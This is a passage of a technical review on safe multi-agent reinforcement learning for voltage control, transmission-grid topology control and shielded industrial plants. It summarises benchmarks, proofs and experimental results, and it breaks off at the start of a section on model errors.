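In *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, Dong and Cui (2026) let each bus keep learning while it controls the feeder. Each bus has a linear controller with one adjustable parameter, its gain $k_i$. They prove that, while power injections are constant, each bus can calculate from its own voltage record how its gain affects a network-wide cost.

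Looking one step ahead, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial k_i} = -2\,e_{0,i}\,e_{1,i} + \lambda_i k_i$$

where $e_{0,i}$ and $e_{1,i}$ are the deviations at bus $i$ before and after the step, and $\lambda_i$ penalises large gains. If both deviations have the same sign, the correction was too weak, and the first term raises the gain. If the sign has flipped, the correction overshot and the gain falls. The full method uses longer records in the same way. It needs no random trial actions.

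Every gain stays within a fixed interval. If all permitted gains satisfy $0 \prec K \prec 2X^{-1}$, where $K$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, one proof establishes stability for any sequence of updates. An engineer still needs some knowledge of $X$, or a generous margin, to choose the intervals, although Dong and Cui describe the method as model-free.

A 30-day simulation of a 33-bus feeder used the full nonlinear equations and demand data from a real Californian grid. The average time outside the voltage band fell from 20.77 minutes a day with fixed gains to 0.90 minutes with controllers that kept learning throughout. This is direct evidence about safety during learning.

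### Stability as a training target

For many industrial processes, nobody has a simple condition like the slope limit. Yao, Han and Yin (2024), in *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee*, have the agents learn a Lyapunov function along with their policies. Each agent's critic predicts the future cost of its part of the plant, and this prediction serves as its local Lyapunov function $L^i$. During training, the agents try to satisfy

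$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(L^i(s^i_{k+1}) - L^i(s^i_k) + \alpha\, c^i_k\big)\Big] \le 0$$

where $s^i_k$ is the state of part $i$ at step $k$, $c^i_k$ is its squared distance from the target and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The sum of the functions must therefore fall on average, and fall faster when the plant is far from its target. Each agent sends the others only its own term of the sum. If three agents report −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the total is −0.4 and the condition holds, although the third part of the plant is getting worse. After training, the agents need no communication.

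Multipliers enforce the condition, so it holds only once training has found a policy that satisfies it, and earlier policies have no guarantee. The proof also assumes that the plant settles into a unique long-run behaviour under the trained policies, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge is hard to verify.

They tested the method on a simulated process with two reactors and a separator, where three agents controlled the heating. The trained agents brought the process close to its target within about an hour and kept it there. Training took up to 8,000 episodes of 2.5 simulated hours each, or about 2.3 years of operation. Updates began only at the 400th episode, so a real plant would have run under untrained controllers for the first 1,000 hours.

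### Stable but outside the limits

A Lyapunov function guarantees that the system returns towards its target but, unlike a barrier function, allows it to cross a limit on the way. Suppose two controllers on one bus have $Xk = 0.9$ each, so each step multiplies the voltage deviation by −0.8. The controllers are stable because the deviation shrinks, but a voltage of 1.08 p.u. first falls to an undervoltage of 0.936, then rises to 1.051, and enters the band only at the third step, at 0.959.

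Shi, Qu and colleagues define stability as convergence to the voltage band, without limiting how long that takes. Feng and colleagues start every training episode with voltage violations at all buses, a condition no operator would deliberately create on a real feeder. Their guarantee covers only buses that have a controller, and in the 123-bus feeders, 14 buses had one.

Inverters have limited capacity, but the proofs of Shi, Qu and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues assume that a controller can respond without limit. Yuan and colleagues include capacity limits and prove that voltages still converge to a single resting point, though that point may lie outside the band. On the toy feeder with strong sun, for example, full absorption lowers the voltage only to 1.06 p.u., so a stable controller would settle there.

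Demand and sunshine also keep changing, so the voltages may never come to rest. Dong and Cui prove that the deviations eventually stay below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(X)}{\lambda_{\min}(X)}}\;\frac{r}{1-\rho}$$

Here $r$ is the largest disturbance in one step, and $\rho$ is the largest fraction of a deviation, measured as $\sqrt{V}$, that can remain after one step. For the two-bus matrix above, with $r = 0.005$ p.u. and $\rho = 0.8$, the bound is 0.061 p.u., which exceeds the permitted 0.05 p.u. Dong and Cui leave strict voltage limits to future work.

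All these proofs use the linear voltage model. They imply stability on the real, nonlinear grid only near its resting point, and Yuan and colleagues do not establish how large a disturbance the controllers can withstand. Simulations with the nonlinear equations are encouraging, but they cover a finite set of scenarios.

Finally, $X$ changes whenever an operator reroutes power through other lines, which happens often on distribution grids. If rerouting raises $X$ by a quarter, the two controllers with $Xk = 0.9$ each multiply the deviation by −1.25, and the oscillation grows although neither policy has changed. An increase of just over 11% is enough to make them unstable. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) addresses voltage control when the layout is uncertain. A simpler precaution is to calculate the slope limits for every layout the operator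 uses and apply the strictest at each bus, though this slows corrections the rest of the time.

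## Rerouting power on a transmission grid

Voltage controllers make continuous adjustments, and engineers can limit how steep those adjustments are. On a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions, agents can also switch connections on or off. Engineers can't limit switching in the same way because a connection is either on or off, and a single wrong switch can black out part of the grid.

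### Switching lines and splitting substations

Topology control changes how the grid is connected instead of how much its generators produce. An operator can switch a line on or off, or change the connections within a substation. In the usual simulations, each substation has two busbars, the conductors to which its lines, generators and loads connect. Normally they all connect to the same busbar. Moving some of them to the other busbar splits the substation into two nodes, which changes the routes power takes through the grid.

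Suppose two lines bring 90 and 70 megawatts into a substation, and two more, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry the power out. When all four lines are connected to the same busbar, the outgoing line with the lower resistance carries 110 megawatts and the other carries 50. If the operator connects the 90-megawatt line and the overloaded line to one busbar and the other two lines to a second, the outgoing lines carry 90 and 70 megawatts. On a real grid, the incoming flows would also shift somewhat. Switching the lines costs almost nothing, whereas redispatching (paying power stations to change their output) can be expensive.

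The difficulty is the number of possible arrangements. Each of $n$ elements can go on either busbar, which gives $2^n$ assignments. Swapping the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so only half of these are distinct, and one of them is the unsplit substation. That leaves

$$2^{\,n-1} - 1$$

ways to split it. A substation with 7 elements has 63, and one with 17 elements has 65,535.

Some of these arrangements are immediately harmful. If the 7 elements are four lines, two generators and a load, 7 of the 63 arrangements leave a generator or the load on a busbar with no line. An agent choosing at random would therefore disconnect a generator or the load one time in nine, even if no line overloaded.

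### From an overload to a blackout

Most research on topology control uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. *RL2Grid* is built on it, and both let a line stay overloaded for at most two steps by default. A line whose flow reaches twice its limit trips immediately. Any line that trips stays out of service for ten steps.

These rules can turn one fault into a blackout. Suppose three parallel lines carry 80 megawatts each. Two have a limit of 120 megawatts, and the third has a limit of 100. A storm disconnects one of the stronger lines, so the other two carry 120 megawatts each. This overloads the weaker line, which trips after a few steps. The last line must then carry all 240 megawatts, twice its limit, and trips immediately. With five-minute steps, the agents have about a quarter of an hour to prevent this.

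The simulated episode ends when part of the grid becomes isolated or the generators cannot meet demand. The main measure of success is survival, the share of the simulated period during which the grid keeps running.

### From contests to a benchmark with several agents

RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests in 2019 (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization*). *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces how the winning methods developed. Early winners already simulated their best few candidate actions before choosing one. The 2022 winner searched through sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does, and the 2023 winners combined PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with hand-written rules.

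Contestants chose their own inputs and shortlists of actions, which made their methods hard to compare. *RL2Grid* standardised the tasks in 2025 and added versions with safety constraints, but one agent still controlled the whole grid.

*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the grid into zones with strong internal connections and few links to the outside, and gives each zone its own agent. It uses 3 zones on a 14-bus grid, 4 on a 36-bus grid and 11 on a 118-bus grid. In the decentralised setting, each agent observes its own zone and some information about the lines that link it to neighbouring zones. The agents act every five minutes, for four weeks on the two smaller grids and one week on the largest.

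Zones give each agent a shorter list of actions, but the number of joint actions is the product of the lengths of these lists. The three agents on the 14-bus grid have 61, 55 and 89 actions, a total of 205, which combine into almost 300,000 joint actions. On the 118-bus grid, one agent has 65,706 actions, and there are around $10^{30}$ joint actions.

In a second type of task, the agents adjust power instead of connections. Each zone's agent manages its batteries and can curtail (reduce) its wind and solar output. One more agent sets the output of the other generators across the whole grid.

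All agents share the safety costs, because an action in one zone can overload a line in another. The first cost covers load shedding (failing to meet demand) and islanding (splitting the grid into disconnected parts):

$$C_L = \mathbb{1}(\text{generation} < \text{demand}) + \mathbb{1}(\text{grid has islands})$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the limit on the total over an episode is zero. The second cost counts overloaded lines and lines that have tripped because of an overload:

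$$C_O = \sum_{\ell}\big(\mathbb{1}(\ell \text{ overloaded}) + \mathbb{1}(\ell \text{ tripped})\big)$$

Its total may not exceed a fixed threshold, which appears to be 50 in the published settings.

### Survival over two years of test data

Marchesini and colleagues tested trained agents on the 14-bus grid with two years of data. The agents could change only the topology. The last column shows survival converted to days, out of a 28-day episode.

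| Controller | Average survival | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.18 | 5.0 |
| MAPPO (one agent per zone) | 0.79 | 22.1 |
| PPO (a single agent) | 0.38 | 10.6 |
| QPLEX (one agent per zone) | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| MAPPO with a multiplier on load shedding and islanding | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| MAPPO with a multiplier on overloads | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| PPO with a multiplier on load shedding and islanding | 0.04 | 1.1 |
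| PPO with a multiplier on overloads | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Plain MAPPO did much better than a single agent that saw the entire grid, so dividing the grid helped here. But even on the smallest of the three grids, MAPPO's average survival was 0.79, so many episodes ended in a blackout. On the 118-bus grid, its survival in the topology task was close to zero.

Redispatching on the 118-bus grid was easier than topology control. Over two years of test data, average survival was 0.58 for MAPPO and 0.67 for a single PPO agent, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing and 0.34 for a simple rule that reconnects lines. A third learning algorithm, MASAC, reached 0.25. MAPPO was ahead of PPO after 3 million training steps, and PPO needed about 10 million to overtake it. Marchesini and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the size of the action space, which grows in proportion to the number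 of generators and batteries in redispatching but exponentially in topology control.

Neither task protects the grid during learning. The agents find out which actions lead to a blackout by causing one in the simulator.

### Why the cost limits made survival worse

The constrained agents use MAPPO-Lagrangian and its single-agent counterpart. None of them did meaningfully better than an agent that takes no action, which may be partly due to how costs are affected when an episode ends early.

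The cost for load shedding and islanding contains little information. The episode ends at the first violation, so the total cost is 1 or 2 whether the blackout comes after an hour or after four weeks. Discounting gives later blackouts a lower cost, but it also means that distant ones count for almost nothing. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a blackout 100 steps ahead counts for 0.37, and one 1,000 steps ahead, or three and a half days, counts for 0.00004. The cost limit is also zero, so the multiplier can never fall, as in Liu and Wu's method.

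The overload cost has a different flaw, which is that it stops accumulating after a blackout. Suppose one policy keeps the grid running for all 8,064 steps, with one line overloaded in 1% of them. Its cost is about 81, which exceeds a limit of 50. Another policy has one line overloaded in half of its steps but causes a blackout after 40 steps. Its cost is 20, so it satisfies the constraint.

A high multiplier can make a blackout the best outcome for the agents. Suppose they earn a reward of 1 per step and have an overloaded line in 10% of steps. At a multiplier of 15, the average penalty is 1.5 per step, so each further step lowers their total return by 0.5 on average. A blackout ends the episode and so avoids all later penalties, and the overload penalty doesn't count the blackout itself.

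The results of Marchesini and colleagues fit this explanation. Marchesini and colleagues call the constrained agents' compliance with their limits promising, but the agents with the overload limit kept the 14-bus grid running for only about a day. The single-agent results in *RL2Grid* fit less well. Constrained PPO also did poorly at keeping the grid running, but it often exceeded its cost limits and had worse overloads than the unconstrained agents. *RL2Grid* suggests that the constraints made the task too difficult to learn. Early blackouts therefore probably explain only part of the failure. A simple test would be to add the overload cost for every step that a blackout cuts off.

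Excessive caution is another possible cause. Marchesini and colleagues found that the constrained MAPPO agents tended to settle on a single topology change that increased the lines' spare capacity. That change kept the grid running for about a fifth of an episode, but it could not handle later changes in conditions.

### Acting only when a line is heavily loaded

Both benchmarks offer an idle rule, which leaves the grid alone while every line is below a set share of its capacity. When a line passes the threshold, the agents take control until the loading falls again. A winner of the first L2RPN contest introduced the idea, and according to Zetto and colleagues, all later solutions used some version of it.

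The rule helps single agents a great deal. In *RL2Grid*, with a threshold of 95%, it changed average survival on the 14-bus grid as follows:

| Algorithm | Without the idle rule | With the idle rule |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| DQN | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| SAC | 0.17 | 0.56 |

Most steps need no action, and an unnecessary one can only do harm. The rule also removes thousands of trivial decisions from training. But it isn't enough on larger grids. With unexpected line outages on the 118-bus grid, it raised PPO's survival only from 0.04 to 0.18.

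With several agents, the rule had the opposite effect on topology control. Average survival in training settled at about 20% on the 14-bus grid, compared with roughly 84% for MAPPO without the rule. Marchesini and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced exploration. Relieving an overload can require coordinated changes in several zones over several steps, and random actions rarely produce such a sequence. Agents that can act only when a line is already heavily loaded have few opportunities to discover one.

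This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. The single agents in these *RL2Grid* tests chose from 50 actions that the researchers had selected because the grid tended to survive them, while the agents in MARL2Grid-TR chose from their full lists of actions.

Earlier work by van der Sar and colleagues shows that a rule of this kind can work with several agents. Their rule activated the agents only when a line was heavily loaded, yet on a grid with five substations the agents performed competitively with single-agent methods. Each learning agent controlled one substation. The agents acted one at a time, which may have made it easier for them to learn from each other's changes, but the grid was also much smaller.

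The idle rule prevents experiments on a healthy grid, so there are fewer risky actions overall, but the remaining experiments all take place when the grid has the least room for error. On a real grid, it would be safer to check each new arrangement and then try it during quiet hours.

### Simulating an action before allowing it

A filter called a shield can use a simulation to calculate the line loadings an action would cause, and reject the action if any line would exceed its limit.

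Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, combines such a filter with a policy that chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting one line. The filter simulates one step ahead. If it predicts a loading above 98%, it vetoes the action and the controller does nothing instead. Malik tested this on the 14-bus grid by forcing a line out of service and running each episode for up to 200 steps:

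| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no filter | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the ordinary policy's survival but did not keep the lines within their limits, as the average peak loading of 114% in the second row shows. This is at odds with Malik's description of safety as a property that the filter enforces regardless of the policy. A veto prevents the agent from making things worse, but doing nothing after an outage may also be unsafe. The hierarchical policy did better largely because it rarely proposed actions the filter had to reject.

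The test also lasted only 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours. On a larger grid, an ordinary policy without a filter survived all 200 steps as well, so that experiment provides little evidence about the filter's value. Malik allowed no learning during the tests. The same filter could run throughout training, where it would have to reject many more actions.

### Replacing the simulation with a learned risk model

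Simulating 65,000 actions at every decision is slow, even though each simulation is quick. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) instead trains a neural network that takes a graph of the grid and a proposed action and predicts the highest line loading one step later. The training data come from simulating actions in states where a line was already heavily loaded.

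At each decision, the controller keeps only the actions with the lowest predicted loading, for example the best 512 out of 66,978 on the 36-bus grid. It then combines the prediction with the preferences of a learned policy:

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\!\Big(\text{preference}(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\widehat{\text{risk}}(a)\Big)$$

Here $\widehat{\text{risk}}$ is the predicted loading, and $\beta$ and $\tau$ determine how much weight it gets. Suppose $\beta/\tau = 10$ and the policy rates two actions equally, with predicted loadings of 0.9 and 1.1. The controller picks the safer action 88% of the time and the one predicted to overload a line 12% of the time, so the model makes risky actions less likely but does not rule them out.

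Dogoulis and Cordy train the risk model and freeze it before the policy starts to learn. From its first step, the policy therefore explores only actions with a low predicted risk, so its early exploration should do less harm than random exploration. Collecting the risk model's training data still involves trying harmful actions, but only in a simulator.

They tested a single agent on five unseen week-long episodes (2,017 steps each) per grid. On the two smaller grids, the reference method simulates every candidate action one step ahead. On the largest grid, it is LJN, a specialised controller based on a winning entry from the 2023 contest.

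| Grid | Measure | PPO | Learned risk model | Reference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Steps survived | 1,679 | 2,017 | 2,017 |
| | Milliseconds per step | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.190 |
| 36 buses | Reward | 120,541 | 149,963 | 158,549 |
| | Milliseconds per step | 4.1 | 0.9 | 184.2 |
| 118 buses | Steps survived | 113 | 435 | 718 |
| | Milliseconds per step | 18.5 | 32.4 | 81.5 |

The risk model was about 6 times faster than exhaustive simulation on the 14-bus grid and 200 times faster on the 36-bus grid, with little or no loss of reward. On the 118-bus grid, it kept the system running for a day and a half on average, almost four times as long as PPO but less than the two and a half days LJN lasted. Its speed advantage over LJN matters little when the controller has five minutes for each decision.

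### How far ahead the filter can see

A filter cannot detect a problem that arises after its simulation ends. Suppose an action leaves a line at 97% of its limit, and rising demand adds 1.5 percentage points per step. A one-step simulation shows 97%, so the filter allows the action. The line passes its limit three steps later and, if the grid tolerates three steps of overload, trips after another three. An eight-step simulation would have shown this at the start. The agent can still act in the meantime, but on many of these grids it cannot change the same substation again for a few steps. Malik's paper acknowledges that a one-step filter does not cover delayed overloads.

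*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 L2RPN contest and directly tests whether looking further ahead helps. The controller normally simulates its candidate actions two steps ahead. If a line is already overloaded and the chosen action would not keep the grid running for eight steps, the controller looks for an action that would keep it running longer. With this extra check, it completed 706 of 764 week-long scenarios, compared with 688 without the check and 152 when no action was taken. In the contest's final test, on a 118-bus grid, the controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios and made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds.

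The controller has no learned policy. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned components to propose actions, rank them or choose them directly, and found no detectable benefit. One policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. On current evidence, simulation contributes more than learning to keeping these grids running.

Zetto and colleagues look further ahead by searching through sequences of actions. On the 14-bus grid, their controller kept the system running 98.4% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the best PPO agent and 10.5% for doing nothing. Training it took about 40 million steps, compared with roughly 100,000 for PPO. A reward of 1 for every step survived worked better than rewards that also included line loadings or energy losses.

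A longer simulation does not help with events that the model leaves out. The forecasts of Krame Kadurha and colleagues do not include unannounced line outages, which the contest generates at random. Their controller avoids most of these outages through a loophole. The contest cancels an outage in a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. This reduced the number of outages from 2,378 to 62 across the 764 scenarios. Without the trick, the controller completed 679 scenarios instead of 706. On a real grid, disconnecting these lines would not prevent outages caused by storms, and the lines would be missing when operators needed them.

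A precaution that better matches the N-1 rule is to simulate each possible line outage after each candidate action. With 512 candidates and 186 lines, this takes about 95,000 simulations per decision. A fast learned risk model could reduce the list to a few candidates for a full check. Shields proved safe in advance move this work to before operation begins, and engineers have developed such shields for some industrial plants.

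Changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as with the two inverters on one feeder, so a filter for several agents must simulate their actions jointly. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues has no separate agents, but it contains a suitable procedure. The procedure starts with the best single action, adds the best action from each other region in turn, and keeps an addition only if simulating the combination shows an improvement. With the 11 zones of MARL2Grid-TR, this would require only about ten additional simulations per decision. Like the inverters' safety layer, the procedure would need central information at every step.

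## Industrial plants with shields computed in advance

A filter that simulates a fixed number of steps can miss a failure that comes later. Engineers can avoid this by calculating, before any learning starts, every state from which a controller can keep the plant safe forever. A shield then allows only actions that keep the plant in those states. It protects an untrained agent as well as a trained one, as long as the model used to compute it is correct. So far, researchers have tested such shields on a few simulated tanks and plants, and more often on games and grid worlds.

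### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard method, which needs two inputs. One is a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level always stays below 100 litres". The other is an abstract model of the plant that lists what could happen after each action and leaves out everything irrelevant to safety. The model needs limits that the real plant never exceeds, but not probabilities or exact physics.

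Their example is a hot-water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The controller chooses a valve setting once a second, but each new setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

Suppose the controller opens the valve at 94 litres. One second later the level is at most 96, so a filter that looks only one second ahead would allow this. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds. If nobody draws any water in that time, the level can reach 100, and the controller can't prevent it.

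The shield calculation treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then picks the worst outcome the model allows. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that satisfy the rule and shrinks it in rounds:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action has all its possible outcomes in } W_k \,\}$$

In the tank, the first round removes the state "98 litres, valve open for one more second", because the level could reach 100. The second round removes "96 litres, open for two more seconds", because it can lead to the state just removed. The state "94 litres, valve closed" survives, since the controller can leave the valve closed.

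When a round removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ contains exactly the states from which the controller can obey the rule forever. In each of these states, the shield allows the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in $W$. At 94 litres the valve must stay closed, but at 93 it may open, because the level can then rise to at most 99. The controller may close the valve only at 4 litres or more, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres.

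The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Two simple learning algorithms found the best policy much sooner with the shield than without it.

Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, so the agent can't get stuck. The shield blocks an action only if some outcome in the model could make a violation unavoidable, so a vaguer model makes the shield stricter. For example, if engineers knew that the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the shield could allow the valve to open at up to 95 litres.

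### Limiting choices or replacing them

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice, much as a safety layer does.

A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts lists of safe actions. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, even with a finished policy, but training must assign a reward to proposed actions that the plant never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving such an action either the reward that its replacement earned or a penalty. With the first option, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions because they work as well as safe ones. A penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid them, but the final policy may still contain some. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training.

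The agent can also rank several actions by preference, and the shield then carries out the first safe one. In one grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path.

### One shield for the whole plant

The obvious approach for several agents is a single shield that checks their joint action, but the number of states grows exponentially. Ten tanks with 50 distinguishable levels each have about $10^{17}$ combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need three years for one round of the calculation.

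In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) found that a shared shield was slow to compute for a line of simulated cars that must keep a safe distance from one another. With only two controlled cars, the computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum distance between cars from 200 metres to 50, the computation took 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the same task took 3 seconds.

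Factored shields, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed in 2021, divide up the state space instead. Each shield covers one region, and an agent joins or leaves a shield as it enters or leaves that region. Brorholt and colleagues point out that this saves little unless agents rarely interact. The method therefore suits robots in a large warehouse better than tanks permanently connected by pipes or inverters on the same feeder.

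### What separate shields rule out

If each agent has its own shield and cannot communicate, every combination of individually allowed actions must be safe. This rules out some joint actions that are safe.

On the toy feeder, where $a_1 + a_2$ may not exceed 4/3, capping both inverters at 0.67 keeps about 74% of the safe joint actions, measured by area, but forbids (1, 0). Capping only inverter 2, at 0.33, keeps 71%, including (1, 0) but not (0, 1). No pair of separate shields can allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1), because it would then also allow (1, 1), which exceeds the limit.

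For ten inverters with caps of 0.13, less than 0.5% of safe joint actions remain allowed, even if only the upper voltage limit counts.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes how a 2022 method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis splits a shared shield into one for each agent. The method starts with one safe joint action and adds actions to the agents' lists as long as every combination remains safe. If two inverters can each choose 0 or 1 and only (1, 1) is unsafe, the method might start with (0, 0) and add 1 to inverter 1's list. It then can't add 1 to inverter 2's list, because that would allow (1, 1). The agents don't need to communicate during operation, but someone must first compute the shared shield, which still requires the exponential calculation.

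Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, later removed the need for a model. Each agent has a neural network that gives its own actions a score $F_i$ between 0 and 1, and its shield allows actions that score above 0.5. Training fits the combined score

$$F(s, \boldsymbol{a}) = \max\big(D(s, \boldsymbol{a}),\; \min_i F_i(s, a_i)\big)$$

to a record of which joint actions caused violations. After a violation at (1, 1), the combined score must fall, so at least one inverter must give full injection a low score. The extra network $D$ handles joint actions such as (1, 0), which are safe although one agent's score is low. Each agent's scores are scaled so that its best action always gets 1, which ensures that its list is never empty.

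The networks learn from violations, so they cannot protect the system at the start of training. The method also assumes that every state has a safe action, and it treats an action as unsafe only if the violation follows immediately. In the hot-water tank, it would therefore accept opening the valve at 94 litres. Melcer and colleagues suggest also treating actions that lead to a dead end as unsafe, but leave this to future work. They tested the method only in a small grid world and a cooking game, where the number of unsafe actions eventually fell to zero.

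### A chemical plant with ten agents

Brorholt and colleagues use no shared shield. Their main industrial example is a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, each with a tank that must contain less than 50 litres. The tanks of units 9 and 10 supply two consumers and must never run empty.

Every half second, each unit's agent opens or closes three inflows. An open inflow carries a random 2.15 to 3.15 litres per second. The agent cannot stop the outflows, and it observes only its own unit's level and a clock. Units 1 to 3 buy material from outside suppliers at changing prices, and the others can also take it free from units upstream. Three inflows give each agent eight possible actions (Brorholt and colleagues count nine), so the plant has over a billion joint actions.

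Unit 9 cannot guarantee its supply alone. Its consumer can draw up to 6.3 litres per second through two pipes, while its one outside supplier may deliver as little as 2.15. With that shortfall, a full tank would empty in 12 seconds. But if the upstream tanks never run empty, three open inflows deliver at least 6.45 litres per second, just enough to cover the demand.

The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for proving that a system of many parts is correct. Each agent $i$ receives its own safety rule $\phi_i$, here that its tank neither overflows nor runs empty. Engineers then compute a shield that enforces this rule on the assumption that the agents before it obey theirs:

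$$\text{if } \phi_1, \dots, \phi_{i-1} \text{ hold, agent } i \text{ keeps } \phi_i$$

Agents 1 to 3 need no assumptions because they buy from outside. Agents 4 and 5 rely on agents 1 to 3, and so on down to agents 9 and 10. This fixed order rules out circular arguments. Without it, two tanks that could refill only from each other might each "guarantee" a supply by assuming the other has one, and both could run dry.

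Units with the same number of outflows can use the same shield, so the whole plant needs only two shields. Computing them took less than a second, whereas computing a single joint shield for all the units would have been infeasible.

The shields also allow Brorholt and colleagues to train the agents one after another, which they call cascading learning. As long as the upstream tanks never run empty, only the consumers affect units 9 and 10, so the researchers train these two agents first and then freeze their policies. Units 6 to 8 depend only on how much units 9 and 10 draw, so their agents learn next. Each agent therefore learns in an environment that other agents' learning no longer changes.

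The table compares the costs of this method with two alternatives, on the plant and on a line of ten cars. A car's cost is its distance to the car ahead, added up over the episode.

| Training method | Chemical plant | Ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading, with shields | 172 | 26,435 |
| One policy for all agents, with shields | 292 | slightly below 71,871 (random actions) |
| MAPPO, without shields | 291 | 16,854 |

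The shields alone do not explain the low cost on the plant. The single policy for all agents had the same shields but did no better than MAPPO, probably because it had to choose among so many joint actions.

With the cars, the best MAPPO policy had the lowest cost because it drove very close to the car ahead and risked a crash. Comparing costs alone would therefore favour the unsafe controller. MAPPO policies still caused many violations after training, although each step in an unsafe state added 1,600 to the cost. The shielded cars caused none in testing. On the plant, the penalty was 25,600, and the MAPPO learning curve has large spikes because a single very unsafe episode can dominate the average.

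The shields also apply during training, so the proof covers even the agents' first random actions. But the plant is simulated, and Brorholt and colleagues built the shields from the same model. The experiment therefore shows that the method scales, but not that it would protect a real plant that differs from its model.

### Promises that depend on each other

The plant's shields work because the guarantees go in one direction, from suppliers to consumers. Two inverters on a feeder can't be ordered this way because each one's safe range depends on the other's setting.

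Adalat and colleagues therefore check the agents' promises all at once. A contract contains one promise per agent, for example that inverter 2 never exceeds 0.33. Before training, a program tests many candidate contracts. For each one, it first checks that the promises together imply the safety rule, then searches for a set of states in which every agent has at least one allowed action and no combination of allowed actions breaks a promise or leaves the set. If the starting state belongs to this set, the contract is safe, even if the promises depend on each other.

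Each contract still rules out some safe joint actions, but the agents can try several contracts. During training, they use each safe contract for a block of episodes, and a selection rule chooses those that earn the most reward increasingly often. On the toy feeder, this could show whether full injection is more useful at inverter 1 or inverter 2.

The proof covers a change of contract only between episodes, when the simulation restarts. A real feeder or plant runs continuously, so an engineer would have to check that its current state is also safe under the new contract before switching.

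The approach did well in six small test worlds, including trains, warehouse robots and a shorter line of cars. In one world, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third passes through, and the third must always have a way back. Separate shields have to allow for the other two walking away, so they keep the third agent out of the doorways. A contract in which the other two promise to stay lets it through. In three of the six worlds, no set of separate shields could satisfy the chosen safety rule. The searches covered up to 12,001 contracts and found up to 390 safe ones.

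### When an agent sees too little

The argument that a shield always leaves at least one action relies on the shield being able to identify the current state. An agent with a limited view may be in any of several states, and an action that is safe in one may be unsafe in another. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits one agent's shield by region and allows only actions that are safe in every region where the agent might be.

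Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how often this leaves no action at all. Their shields use each robot's past observations to track which states are still possible, without any communication. The table shows results for three robots that moved at random on a grid of 4 by 4 cells, with 9 obstacles:

| Shield | Range of view | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield had no safe action to offer | Runs in which all robots reached their targets |
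|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield never ran out of safe actions, but mostly because it kept the robots in place. The permissive shield let them move more, but risked leaving them with no action it could guarantee was safe. Giving the robots a wider view nearly solved this problem. For a plant, an additional sensor or a shared measurement may therefore be more useful than a better learning algorithm.

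A real controller must do something even when no action is certain to be safe. In that case, the Tempest tools, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, allow the least risky actions. This keeps the controller running, but its safety is no longer guaranteed.

### When the model is wrong

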